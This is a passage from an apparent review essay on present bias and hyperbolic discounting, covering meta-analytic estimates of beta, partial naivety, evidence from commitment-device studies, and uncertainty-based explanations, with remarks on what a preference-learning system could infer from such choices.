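*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of beta from 28 articles that used Andreoni and Sprenger's method. About 77 percent of the estimates were below 1. The average was 0.95 when the analysis allowed for real differences between studies, and 0.99 when it weighted each estimate only by its precision. Under the first method, the average was 0.98 for money alone and 0.88 for effort, though the effort figure is based on only 24 estimates from nine studies.

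Imai and colleagues also looked for selective reporting. If researchers published every result, imprecise experiments should miss the true value equally often in both directions. But in the effort studies, less precise estimates of beta were also lower, which may be because imprecise results that showed no bias went unpublished. A standard error of 0.05 went with a beta about 0.10 below that of a perfectly precise study. One correction extends this trend to a standard error of zero and puts beta for effort at 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias. Two other corrections give 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues prefer this range. With only nine studies, it is hard to be confident which correction is right.

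*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is a newer and larger analysis, pooling 86 studies, and it finds more bias. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimates a beta of 0.94 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For non-monetary rewards, it estimates a beta of 0.75 (0.643 to 0.857) and finds no sign of selective reporting. It also finds less bias for effort than for rewards such as real consumption, which helps to explain why Imai and colleagues, whose non-monetary studies all used effort, found a beta closer to 1.

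| Reward | Imai and colleagues | Cheung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.98 (0.99 to 1.00 after correction) | 0.94 after correction |
| Other rewards | 0.88, effort only (0.90 to 0.99 after correction) | 0.75, effort and consumption |

How soon an "immediate" payment arrives also matters, as the Kenyan study suggested. In Imai and colleagues' data, beta for money was about 0.04 lower when participants were paid by the end of the session than when they were paid later that day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. The "now" in the beta-delta model may therefore last only hours, in which case someone who orders lunch in the morning is already choosing for the future.

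These averages would not produce most of the reversals in the earlier examples. Taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow requires a beta below 0.91, and both estimates for money are higher. Putting off the seven hours of unpleasant work requires a beta below 0.875, and the average for effort is slightly above that. The diner's choice of cake requires a beta below 0.67. The average for non-monetary rewards is higher, at 0.75, but its confidence interval includes 0.67.

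A small bias can still cause large losses when it recurs. Suppose an hour of paperwork would save someone three minutes on every later day. With β = 0.94, an hour today counts as 60 minutes, while an hour tomorrow plus the lost three minutes counts as 63 × 0.94, or about 59. A naive person therefore puts the paperwork off until tomorrow, and does the same every day after that. A learner that observed them for a year would record hundreds of refusals to do something that makes up for the hour in 20 days.

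### How much people differ

The averages also hide large differences between people. In the studies that Halevy reviews, the share of people who are less patient about the present than about the future ranges from 17 percent in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment to 54 percent in another, and a few studies find almost no support for the pattern. Most of these studies did not measure all three of his properties, so the shares do not show how many people would change their plans.

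Reversals in the other direction are common too. Augenblick and colleagues cite two studies of choices about money in which 45 to 47 percent of people were inconsistent. Of the inconsistent people, 80 percent were present-biased in one study and about 60 percent in the other. The rest of the inconsistent people were more patient about the present than about the future. An average beta of 0.93 could describe a population in which everyone is slightly biased, or one in which a third of people have a beta of 0.8 and the rest have no bias. A learner that assigned everyone the average would be wrong about everyone in the second population.

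Who takes part may also affect the results. Much of the evidence comes from university students, though Imai and colleagues' data cover 29 countries. Cheung et al. (2020) studied a young sample and found strong present bias for both food and money. Participants took 4.2 percent more food and 7 percent more money on the sooner date when that date was the day they chose. Cheung et al. suggest that carefully designed studies may have missed present bias for money because the people in those studies had higher incomes and no serious problems with self-control. In Cheung et al.'s sample, choices about money also predicted body mass index, drinking, smoking and academic performance better than choices about food did, so studies that use money can still be informative.

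The biases they measured for food and for money were only moderately correlated, so a person who is impatient about one may be patient about the other. That is a problem for any method that measures beta in one domain and applies it in another. Cerrone et al. (2026) raise this objection to experiments that estimate how well people foresee their own bias, because those experiments assume that the bias is the same for work and for money.

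## Do people know their own bias, and what do commitment devices show?

How biased people are is separate from how well they foresee their bias. The naive agent at the gym foresaw none of its change of mind and the sophisticated agent foresaw all of it, but a person can also foresee part of it, which economists call partial naivety. O'Donoghue and Rabin model this with two values of β. The actual β determines what a person does at the time, while the believed β determines what they expect to do and therefore which arrangements they make beforehand.

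The gym visit from earlier takes effort worth 16 now and brings a benefit of 30 later. There is no long-run discounting, and the person's actual β is 0.4. At the door the benefit counts as only 12, so the person goes home. Suppose the gym lets members name a fine that they will pay later if they skip the session. A member goes if β × (30 + fine) is more than 16, so with a β of 0.4 the fine must be above 10. But members choose the fine using their believed β. Since they might fall ill and have to pay it, they choose a fine only slightly larger than they think they need.

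| Believed β | Fine they think they need | What they do | Result, valued in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | Above 10 | Sign up for a fine of 11 and exercise | 14 |
| 0.5 | Above 2 | Sign up for a fine of 3, go home and pay it | −3 |
| 0.6 or more | None | Refuse the contract and go home | 0 |

The member who foresees part of the bias does worse than the one who foresees none of it. Even a tiny error is enough, since someone who believed their β was 0.41 would think a fine of 9.1 sufficient and would lose all of it. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) derives the same effect in a model of savings contracts. The people most at risk in the model know they have a problem but greatly underestimate it, so they readily accept penalties too small to work. People who nearly understand their bias see that they need a large penalty, but the risk of having to pay it may deter them.

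### How much of their bias people foresee

The direct way to measure the believed β is to ask people what they will do and then watch what they do. Augenblick and Rabin did this with 100 participants over seven weeks in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, some immediately and some on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83.

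Judging by their predictions, participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias, according to the abstract on Rabin's website. If their true β is 0.83, they believe it is about 0.97 or 0.98 and would see almost no reason to buy commitment. Augenblick and Rabin also found that people wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks right after finishing some than before starting. So a plan depends partly on how the person feels while making it, and a learner that treats the plan as the person's considered view may be recording their tiredness.

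Gym members seem to foresee more of their bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a fitness centre in a Midwestern American city. Members who were not paid to attend forecast 11.5 visits over the next four weeks and made 7.2. The researchers also paid randomly chosen members for each visit, and asked everyone what such payments would be worth to them. From the answers and the attendance records, they estimated an actual β of 0.55 and a believed β of 0.84, which means members foresaw about a third of their bias.

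Overestimating future free time could produce the same gap between forecast and attendance, so how much of the gap is attributed to bias and how much to optimism depends on the model. People can also learn about their bias. Some members saw a graph of their own past visits and read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This information lowered their believed β from 0.86 to 0.78.

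### Locked accounts, smoking deposits and gym memberships

Researchers often use commitment devices to infer whether people know their own bias. If someone restricts their own later choices and gets nothing else in return, they presumably expect to choose badly. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) reserves the word "commitment" for such "pure" restrictions. This excludes a pension that also saves tax or an account that keeps money from a spouse.

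Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, came close to a pure test with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients an account that paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one but locked the money away until a date or an amount that the client chose, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about 81 percent of what clients had held at the start.

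Part of that increase may have come from the sales visit. A third group received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of a locked account. Savings grew by an average of 288 pesos more among clients offered the account than in this group, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the share of clients whose savings grew by at least a fifth was 6.4 percentage points higher among those offered the account, so the account probably had some effect of its own.

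The evidence on what the clients wanted is mixed too. Women who had given present-biased answers to survey questions about money were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account, but the link for men was weak and could have been due to chance. Answers about rice and ice cream, which are closer to consumption, did not predict who opened an account. Half of the accounts never received a deposit after the opening 100 pesos. Yet when 110 of the accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money in for another term, which suggests that those who used the device liked it.

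Some of the women may have been guarding the money from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that ran the project, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered a locked account. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely than single women to open one, which is evidence against the idea that women simply wanted to keep money from their husbands. But most single women in the Philippines live with relatives, so they may also have had someone to guard money from.

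Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a harsher device with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed up put money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. John reports that 11 percent signed up, and that the offer raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points. If the offer affected only those who signed up, about 27 percent of them quit because of it. But 66 percent of those who signed up failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average.

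Gym memberships are a less pure case, because a membership is also a way to buy exercise. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) compared what American members paid with how often they went. Fewer than 20 percent of those on monthly contracts and fewer than 25 percent of those on annual contracts went often enough to make the membership cheaper than paying per visit. The average member could have saved $600 by paying at the door. A sophisticated person might accept that loss because a fee for each visit would be one more reason to stay at home. A naive person would buy the same contract because they expected to go more often. The overpayment alone doesn't show which kind of person a member is, though Carrera and colleagues' forecasts suggest that many members are naive.

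### When people break their commitments

John tested her account of weak penalties with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone received a free savings account and drew up a personal savings plan. She then offered half of them a contract that made the plan binding. It required regular deposits, and clients who missed them paid a penalty they had chosen themselves, which went to charity. She offered another quarter a locked account like the one in Ashraf and colleagues' study.

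| | Deposit contract | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in bank savings, across everyone offered it | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Clients who did not follow through | 55% defaulted and paid a penalty | 79% made no further deposit |

The deposit contract nearly tripled the effect on savings, but most clients who signed it still defaulted. The penalties were 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. This pattern suggests that bad luck was not the main cause. A client who lost their income would be right to stop, but random setbacks over several months would have left many people partway through.

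John also combined survey measures of time inconsistency and perceived temptation into a rough measure of self-awareness. Among people with the same degree of inconsistency, the more self-aware were less likely to sign, chose higher penalties when they did, and defaulted less. Her model predicts this pattern, although the measure may also pick up other traits. If anything, then, signing the contract suggested poor self-awareness.

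Most people followed through in only a few of the studies John compares. In one of them, by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015), workers set their own output targets and earned less if they missed them. John points out that the workers chose cautious targets and that the researchers set the penalties, which were large. The workers seem to have known what they could achieve, and they didn't have to judge how large a penalty they needed. Carrera and colleagues add that in this study, as in Ashraf and colleagues', the more impatient people wanted commitment more. Two other studies, including John's, found the reverse.

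### Why few people pay for commitment

Laibson argues that people rarely buy commitment, which is puzzling if present bias is common and people are sophisticated about it. In his model, demand depends on how much the value of a person's time varies, how much they lose by delaying, how naive they are about their bias, and what the commitment itself costs. He concludes that the costs of commitment often exceed the benefits people perceive, so demand for it is the exception.

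A simplified version of an example from Carrera and colleagues shows how uncertainty and naivety combine. Suppose the effort of a gym visit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, and the later benefit is 8. On 20 percent of days the effort exceeds the benefit, so the person should stay home. A contract that forces them to go every day leaves them worse off by an average of 1 on those days.

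With a believed β of 0.84, they expect to go whenever the effort is below 6.72. They therefore expect to skip a worthwhile visit on only 12.8 percent of days, at an average loss of 0.64, so the contract looks like a bad deal, with an expected daily gain of 0.08 against a loss of 0.20. But with an actual β of 0.55, they go only when the effort is below 4.4. They miss worthwhile visits on 36 percent of days, at an average loss of 1.8, and the contract would gain them 0.65 a day for the same loss of 0.20. They refuse a contract that would help them because they overestimate their β.

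Self-knowledge would make this person want the contract, but only because the contract leaves them no choice. If it only imposed a fine, they could stay at home and pay. People who realise how often they would do that have more reason to refuse such a contract. Carrera and colleagues found that information that made members more aware of their bias cut the share who took contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points.

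Demand for commitment also depends on its price. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants make their early work plans more binding, demand dropped sharply once the option cost a small amount. Frank Schilbach's study of drinkers gives stronger evidence of real demand. John reports that 49 percent chose payments conditional on passing an alcohol test when this cost them nothing, and 32 percent still did when it meant giving up money.

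### Contracts for more visits and for fewer

Carrera and colleagues looked for mistakes by offering commitments in opposite directions. Gym members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. They also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went 11 times or fewer. The researchers repeated both choices with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

Between 32 and 64 percent of members took the contracts for more visits, depending on the threshold, and between 27 and 34 percent took the contracts for fewer. Nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold. Members who took one kind were more likely to take the other.

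Nobody can want to force themselves both above and below the same number of visits. Some members may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt pressure to accept or trusted that researchers would only offer something useful. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because about 95 percent of members answered two numeracy questions correctly, and excluding those who failed attention checks hardly changed the results.

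Choosing a contract also did not identify the people it would help most. In one wave, the researchers randomly gave some members an offer of $80 if they made 12 visits. The offer added 3.5 visits for members who had wanted the contract and 4.0 for those who had not. The researchers estimate that people who took the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69, counting health benefits. About a third of them missed the target and lost the money, and others put off their visits until the end, then crammed them in. Paying everyone for each visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

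The payments also provide another way to measure what people want. Someone who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would give up $10 for it, the other $2 is what they would pay to get themselves to the gym more often. By the more cautious of two calculations, members valued each additional visit at $1.78 beyond what they would earn from it. This measure rose when members learned about their bias, as it should if it tracks self-knowledge, while take-up of contracts fell. But it is too noisy to use on one person, because about a third of individual values were negative, as if those members would pay to exercise less.

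### Whether self-knowledge makes people save

People who know about their bias can commit themselves in advance, but they can also save more, or give up and spend. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) showed that when someone spreads a fixed sum over a lifetime, the response depends on θ, a measure of how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. The sophisticated person saves a larger share than the naive one if θ is above 1, a smaller share if it is below 1, and the same share if it is exactly 1.

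A three-period example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 shows two opposing effects. Both people know that they are free to spend in the second period, but only the sophisticated one expects to overspend then. That expectation makes saving less attractive, because the next self will waste some of the money, but also more urgent, because the last self will otherwise have little. With θ = 0.5 the first effect is stronger, and the sophisticated person saves 31.0 percent of the money in the first period, while the naive person saves 33.3 percent. With θ = 2 the second effect is stronger, and the sophisticated person saves 58.9 percent, while the naive person saves 58.6 percent.

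The result holds for any discount function, so how a person discounts the future does not affect who saves more. It fails once the model includes risky wages or limits on borrowing, which most savers face. Even so, it means that a learner that saw only the savings of two people with θ = 1 could not tell which of them knew about their bias.

### What a learner can infer

Buying a commitment gives some evidence of what a person wants to do, but it may be weak. Carrera and colleagues calculate that if 5 percent of people want an option and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, 14 percent will take it. Only about a third of those takers would actually want it. A learner could remove some of this noise by offering the opposite commitment as well and giving less weight to anyone who accepts both. But Carrera and colleagues found that even the gym members who took only the contract for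 more visits did not place a higher value on changing their behaviour. Accepting a free offer, such as a phone's screen-time limit, is weaker evidence than paying for one.

Buying a commitment device also need not show that people know their own bias. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes people who join restrictive organisations because earlier members did well there. They get the benefit of commitment without forming a view of their own bias. So a learner can take the choice as a hint about the person's goal without concluding that the person has a low β or knows about it.

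Someone's refusal of a commitment device is evidence of almost nothing about their bias. They may have no bias, may not know about it, may expect to have too many good reasons to break the rule, or may realise that the penalty is too small to stop them. Each explanation calls for different help. A learner that took every refusal to mean the person was content with how they already behave would be wrong about naive people, who don't know about their bias and whose behaviour departs furthest from their plans.

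A broken commitment is better evidence about the person's forecast than about their goal. The gym member who paid the fine of 3 valued the session at 14 from the start and misjudged what it would take to get there. The timing of the failure can help separate misjudgment from bad luck. Someone who stops on the first day probably chose the wrong penalty, while someone who keeps going for months and then stops may have lost a job or fallen ill. An assistant that holds its user to a plan should also ask for a forecast each time. A gap between forecast and behaviour in any one week could be an accident, but repeated gaps reveal a person's naivety without requiring them to buy anything.

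## Is hyperbolic discounting a mistake or a sensible response to uncertainty?

A gap between plan and behaviour is a mistake only if nothing justifies the change. Some promised rewards never arrive, so it makes sense to value a reward less the longer the wait. If people discount hyperbolically for reasons like this, a preference learner that "corrected" their choices would be overriding good judgment. Several theories derive hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty, without assuming any failure of self-control. Depending on the theory, the person is unsure whether the reward will come, when it will come, how good it will be, or how to work out what it is worth.

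### An unknown risk of losing the reward

Suppose a reward may disappear before it is collected, as when a debtor may default or another animal may raid a food store. If the chance of this per unit of time is a constant r, called the hazard rate, the probability that the reward is still there at time t is e^(−rt). Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that this survival curve is also a discount function, because someone with a 60 percent chance of getting a reward should value it at 60 percent of what it would be worth now. Discounting is therefore exponential when the hazard rate is known.

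People seldom know the hazard rate, though. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed what follows if the rate is constant but unknown. Let r come from an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high rates are rare. The chance that the reward survives to time t is the average of e^(−rt) over all possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−r/k) e^(−rt) dr = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

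Averaging over an exponentially distributed hazard rate r gives the hyperbolic discount function, where k is the average hazard rate. The curve flattens because a reward that lasts 100 days probably had a low hazard rate all along, so one more day adds little risk. Other distributions of r give roughly similar curves. Some machine agents that combine several discount rates use the same averaging.

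But a person who waits also learns about the risk of losing the reward. If the reward has survived for s periods, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of each possible hazard rate r by e^(−rs). The result is another exponential distribution with a lower mean, k′ = k/(1+ks), so the person now discounts by 1/(1+k′t).

| When the person chooses | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
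| 30 days ahead | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| On day 30, having learned from survival (k′ = 0.029) | 100 | 106.9 | $110 |
| On day 30, starting again from k = 0.2 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

The person who updates keeps to the plan, because survival to day s multiplies the value of both rewards by 1 + ks and so cannot change which is worth more. The preference reverses only in the last row, where the person ignores 30 days of evidence that the payer is reliable.

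Resetting the discount parameter to k = 0.2 is reasonable if the offer comes from a new payer. Someone may take the earlier reward from each stranger but wait for people they know, without ever abandoning a plan. In Halevy's terms, these choices violate stationarity but not time consistency, so a person can have a hyperbolic discount curve without being time-inconsistent.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make the same objection using O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of unpleasant work planned for April 1. They argue that if the task still hasn't gone away as April 1 approaches, the estimated hazard rate falls, so the person should become more determined not to postpone it. By the calculation above, the person's determination would stay the same. Either way, Sozou's model does not explain why people put the work off.

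The model predicts that people will wait more readily for someone they trust. Alvin Mahrer found in 1956 that children chose delayed rewards more often when he strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's idea into two testable assumptions: people think the chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and they value the reward at its expected value. The second assumption excludes any dislike of waiting itself. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) allow for this dislike. In their theory, doubts about a promise make the discount rate fall with the waiting time, and this effect adds to any pure time preference.

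### Rewards that may arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin find that uncertainty about the timing of rewards can produce real reversals. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat it before the blackbird does.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 12 and due on day 20. Crows take the fruit at a hazard rate of 0.05 a day. On any given day before its due date, each fruit has a 4 percent chance of ripening, which adds up to 40 percent for the raspberries and 80 percent for the blackberries. The table shows the expected value of each bush if the fruit is still there and unripe.

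| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | Blackberries |
| 5 | 8.1 | 7.7 | Raspberries |

The bird should start at the blackberry bush and switch to the raspberries soon after day 2. The blackberries are worth watching at first because they have a large chance of ripening early, but that chance shrinks each day they don't ripen. The raspberries' chance shrinks too, but this matters less because they are worth less. If the fruit always ripened on its due date, the bird would choose the raspberries from the start and never switch.

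The result depends on when each reward is likely to arrive. If the raspberries might ripen early, during a stretch when the blackberries could not, seeing no ripe fruit in that time would make the raspberries less attractive instead. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, mention a related case studied by the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable. When a reward fails to come, the person waiting sensibly concludes that it may take much longer and settles for something immediate.

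Such a reversal is not a mistake, so the bird would refuse to commit to the blackberries in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin add an assumption to explain why animals and people ever restrict their own choices. They suppose that a bird can judge how good a reward is and when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Evolution therefore gives the bird urges that work well on average but mislead it in a laboratory, where food always arrives on schedule.

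In the early 1970s, Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie ran experiments in which pigeons chose between a smaller portion of food sooner and a larger one later, and could change their choice while they waited. Pecking a third key at the start removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used this key regularly at first. Most of those that later did had often switched to the smaller portion, and many of them then waited for the larger one.

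Dasgupta and Maskin's theory fits this pattern, because a bird needs experience to discover that its urges are misleading. But a present-biased bird that slowly learned about its own bias would behave the same way. Their theory also doesn't explain why evolution did not give birds a way to switch off an urge that has proved harmful, which they admit is a puzzle. If they are right, hyperbolic discounting is sensible in the conditions where it evolved, but a mistake for someone who is saving for Christmas and knows exactly when the money will be useful.

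### The certainty of the present

In 2008, Halevy proposed another explanation, that people treat the present differently from every later date because only the present is certain. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each week that a promised payment falls through. Then $100 now is certain, while $110 in four weeks has a 96 percent chance of arriving. If both payments are delayed by another 26 weeks, the chances are 77 and 74 percent. Someone who weighted payments by their probability would choose the $110 both times.

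Many people give certain outcomes extra weight, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the certainty effect. They would choose a certain $100 over a risky $110, but would choose the $110 if both payments were risky. If this means multiplying every probability below 1 by the same factor β, Halevy's model gives a reward t periods away the weight β(δ(1−r))^t, where δ is the discount factor and r is the risk of losing the reward in each period. This is beta-delta discounting, except that the bias comes from the risk and would disappear if r were zero.

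Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma ran an experiment in 1995 that separates the two explanations. They offered different groups a choice between 100 guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later, and varied the probability that the chosen payment would be made.

| Chance of payment | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
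| 90% | 54% | 25% | 29 points |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

When the payments were certain, people were much less patient if the earlier one was immediate than if both were in the future. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, this difference nearly disappeared. A discount function alone cannot explain this, because halving the probability of both payments should not change which one people prefer. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman found the same pattern in 2005. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, also report that a disproportionate preference for certainty fits their data on risky payments over time surprisingly well.

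Halevy's explanation only partly justifies hyperbolic discounting. The risk may be real, but giving certainty extra weight breaks the standard rules of rational choice under risk. The resulting reversals are also time-inconsistent, because a person facing a constant, known hazard rate learns nothing in 26 weeks but still switches from the $110 to the $100 when the $100 becomes certain. Some theorists reply that the person could count the risk they have already run as part of the choice, and so keep to the plan.

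### Forecasts that blur with distance

Gabaix and Laibson assume a person who is perfectly patient and sure to receive the reward, but unsure how good it will be. The person imagines the reward and gets an impression of its value, which is noisier the further away the reward is.

A sensible person doesn't take a noisy impression at face value. They combine it with what they know about events of that kind, and the noisier the impression, the closer their estimate stays to the usual value, μ. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the average estimate of an event with true value u is

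μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the noise per period divided by the variance of events of this kind. If the usual value is zero, the estimate is u/(1 + αt), which is what a hyperbolic discounter with k = α would give. Noise that grows in some other way produces a different curve, and exponential discounting requires noise that grows exponentially.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2 and hitting the pothole a loss of 4, so the driver should swerve. But most potholes cause a loss of about 1, and this one is hard to see. With the numbers they choose, the driver's estimate of the loss moves only a tenth of the way from 1 to 4, reaching 1.3, so the driver carries on and hits the pothole. An observer who could see the pothole clearly might think the driver didn't care about the future.

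This model does produce reversals. Suppose α = 0.2, dollars stand for well-being and the usual value is zero. The person then values the $100 and $110 in the earlier table at 14.3 and 15.3 when the $100 is 30 days away, and at 100 and 91.7 on the day it arrives. In Sozou's model, the person reverses only if they ignore what they have learned. Here they use all the information they have, but on day 30 they can judge the $100 more accurately than the $110, which is still a day away. They would not pay for commitment, because their later choice is better informed than their plan.

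The model predicts that people will be more patient when they have more experience, more time to think or more at stake. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little when the same choice took the form of foraging. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing unpleasant work between dates chose more patiently. Both results fit the theory, but the people in the second experiment may also have been more patient because a temptation faded during the hour.

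The model also predicts that a pleasant but worse-than-usual event will look better the further away it is, because the estimate moves up towards the usual value. Someone might therefore accept an invitation to a dull party months ahead and dread the party on the day.

Imperfect foresight is least convincing as an explanation of familiar choices. A gym member who has gone 50 times should have a good idea of what another visit would be like, but the members in Carrera and colleagues' study still expected many more visits than they made. Gabaix and Laibson say that their mechanism exists alongside present bias and ordinary discounting.

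### The difficulty of the calculation

People may also discount hyperbolically because they find delayed payments hard to value. Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, argued that the kind of evidence that rejects exponential discounting can just as easily reject hyperbolic discounting, and that people seem to compare options by how similar they are. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested a broader version of this idea with tasks that required the same calculation as valuing a delayed payment but involved no delay.

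In one experiment, 500 people made 18 choices about delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. They also made 18 matching choices about payments they would receive immediately, but which shrank by 4 percent a set number of times. For example, $50 shrunk 12 times is worth about $31. Patience and self-control are irrelevant to the choices about shrunken payments, and any answer other than the correct one loses money. The researchers paid some participants according to these choices, but the delayed payments, with delays of up to seven years, were hypothetical.

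People made the same errors in both tasks. They undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, as a hyperbolic discounter would. For delayed payments, the annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year of delay. For shrunken payments, it fell by 4.8 points with every 12 extra steps of shrinking, which is 86 percent as much. People's answers in the two tasks were also correlated (r = 0.34).

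Two further tests point the same way:

- The researchers asked another 645 people how sure they were of their own valuations, and gave them some of the choices twice. Among people who were sure and consistent, the fall in impatience with longer delays was only a tenth as large as among the rest. Choices about food-delivery vouchers that 500 people could really win gave similar results.
- They made the choices harder for another 302 people by writing amounts or dates as sums, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and allowing only 25 seconds. These people became more hyperbolic and less sure of their answers.

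When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to payments that were shrunk but not delayed, they estimated a β of 0.85. A learner that estimated β from the shape of someone's discount curve could therefore mistake difficulty with arithmetic for weakness of will.

Complexity did not explain one effect. Moving both payments 4 to 6 months further into the future lowered the implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, which is the direction present bias predicts. The same change to the shrunken payments had the opposite effect, and people unsure of their answers showed no more of the bias than people who were sure. The results are therefore consistent with a small true present bias, with error producing most of the hyperbolic curve. The experiment used money and vouchers, so whether the same holds for choices about food or effort is still an open question.

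### Commitment, regret and changes of mind without news

Theories based on uncertainty have the most trouble explaining people who change their minds without learning anything new. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* describe an experiment with thirsty people. When juice was available immediately, 60 percent chose it over twice as much five minutes later. When both options were 20 minutes further away, only 30 percent chose the smaller amount. Juice is familiar, the arithmetic is easy, and the larger amount is unlikely to become unavailable within five minutes. Halevy's explanation might still apply, because only the immediate juice is completely certain. The experiment also compares choices at two delays, so it does not show anyone revising a plan.

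Demand for commitment is stronger evidence of present bias, since people who expect to change their minds for a good reason should want to keep their options open. In the Philippine studies, smokers risked their own money and savers locked theirs away, which makes little sense if they were only allowing for risk or imperfect foresight. Gabaix and Laibson count the generally low demand for commitment in favour of their theory, but naive present-biased people wouldn't pay for it either.

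Regret is weaker evidence of a self-control problem than it seems, because people also regret decisions that were the best they could make with the information they had. A driver who hits a pothole they didn't see wishes they had swerved. Regret points to a self-control problem only when the person expected it. If a gym member says on Sunday that they will be sorry if they skip Friday's session, and then skips it, a failure to foresee the regret can't explain the choice.

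Not everyone agrees that changing your mind without new information is a mistake. Schwarz, for example, is not entirely convinced that time inconsistency is a failure of ideal rationality.

### When changing tastes look like a bias

Experiments on changes of mind usually ask people to plan at one date and choose again at a later one. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove that a change of mind in this design need not show time inconsistency if people may learn about their tastes or circumstances in between. When preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it, the results rule out time consistency only if the ranking of some pair of options reverses with probability one, rather than just most of the time.

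Suppose someone plans on Sunday to go to the gym and then skips nine sessions out of ten. On those nine days, skipping is better by 1, but on the tenth, when they are tense and need the exercise, going is better by 10. If they must choose in advance between always going and always skipping, going is the right plan because it is better by an average of 0.1 a day. Once they know what kind of day it is, they are also right to skip nine times out of ten.

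Shifts in average choices can be misleading too. Suppose someone must divide 40 tasks between this week and next, and each task in a week is a little more unpleasant than the one before. They expect the two weeks to be equally busy, so they plan 20 tasks for each. When this week arrives, they learn whether tasks next week will be 1.6 or 0.4 times as unpleasant as they are now. They do about 25 tasks now in the first case and about 11 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, they do 18 tasks now on average, instead of the planned 20. A researcher who ignored this information would estimate a β of 0.82 for someone with no present bias.

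Uncertainty about this week rather than next week has the opposite effect. With the same two numbers, the average rises to 22 tasks, so this kind of news could hide a real bias. More generally, a lemma in Strack and Taubinsky's appendix shows that, for choices of this kind, the average revision depends on the sum of a term for uncertain tastes and the logarithm of β, so the average alone cannot separate the two.

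This weakens the evidence from Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, where the gap between plan and choice was about as large as in the 40-task example. But it does not make changing tastes the best explanation, because people whose circumstances may change should value flexibility, and the participants who put work off were the ones who tended to make their plans binding.

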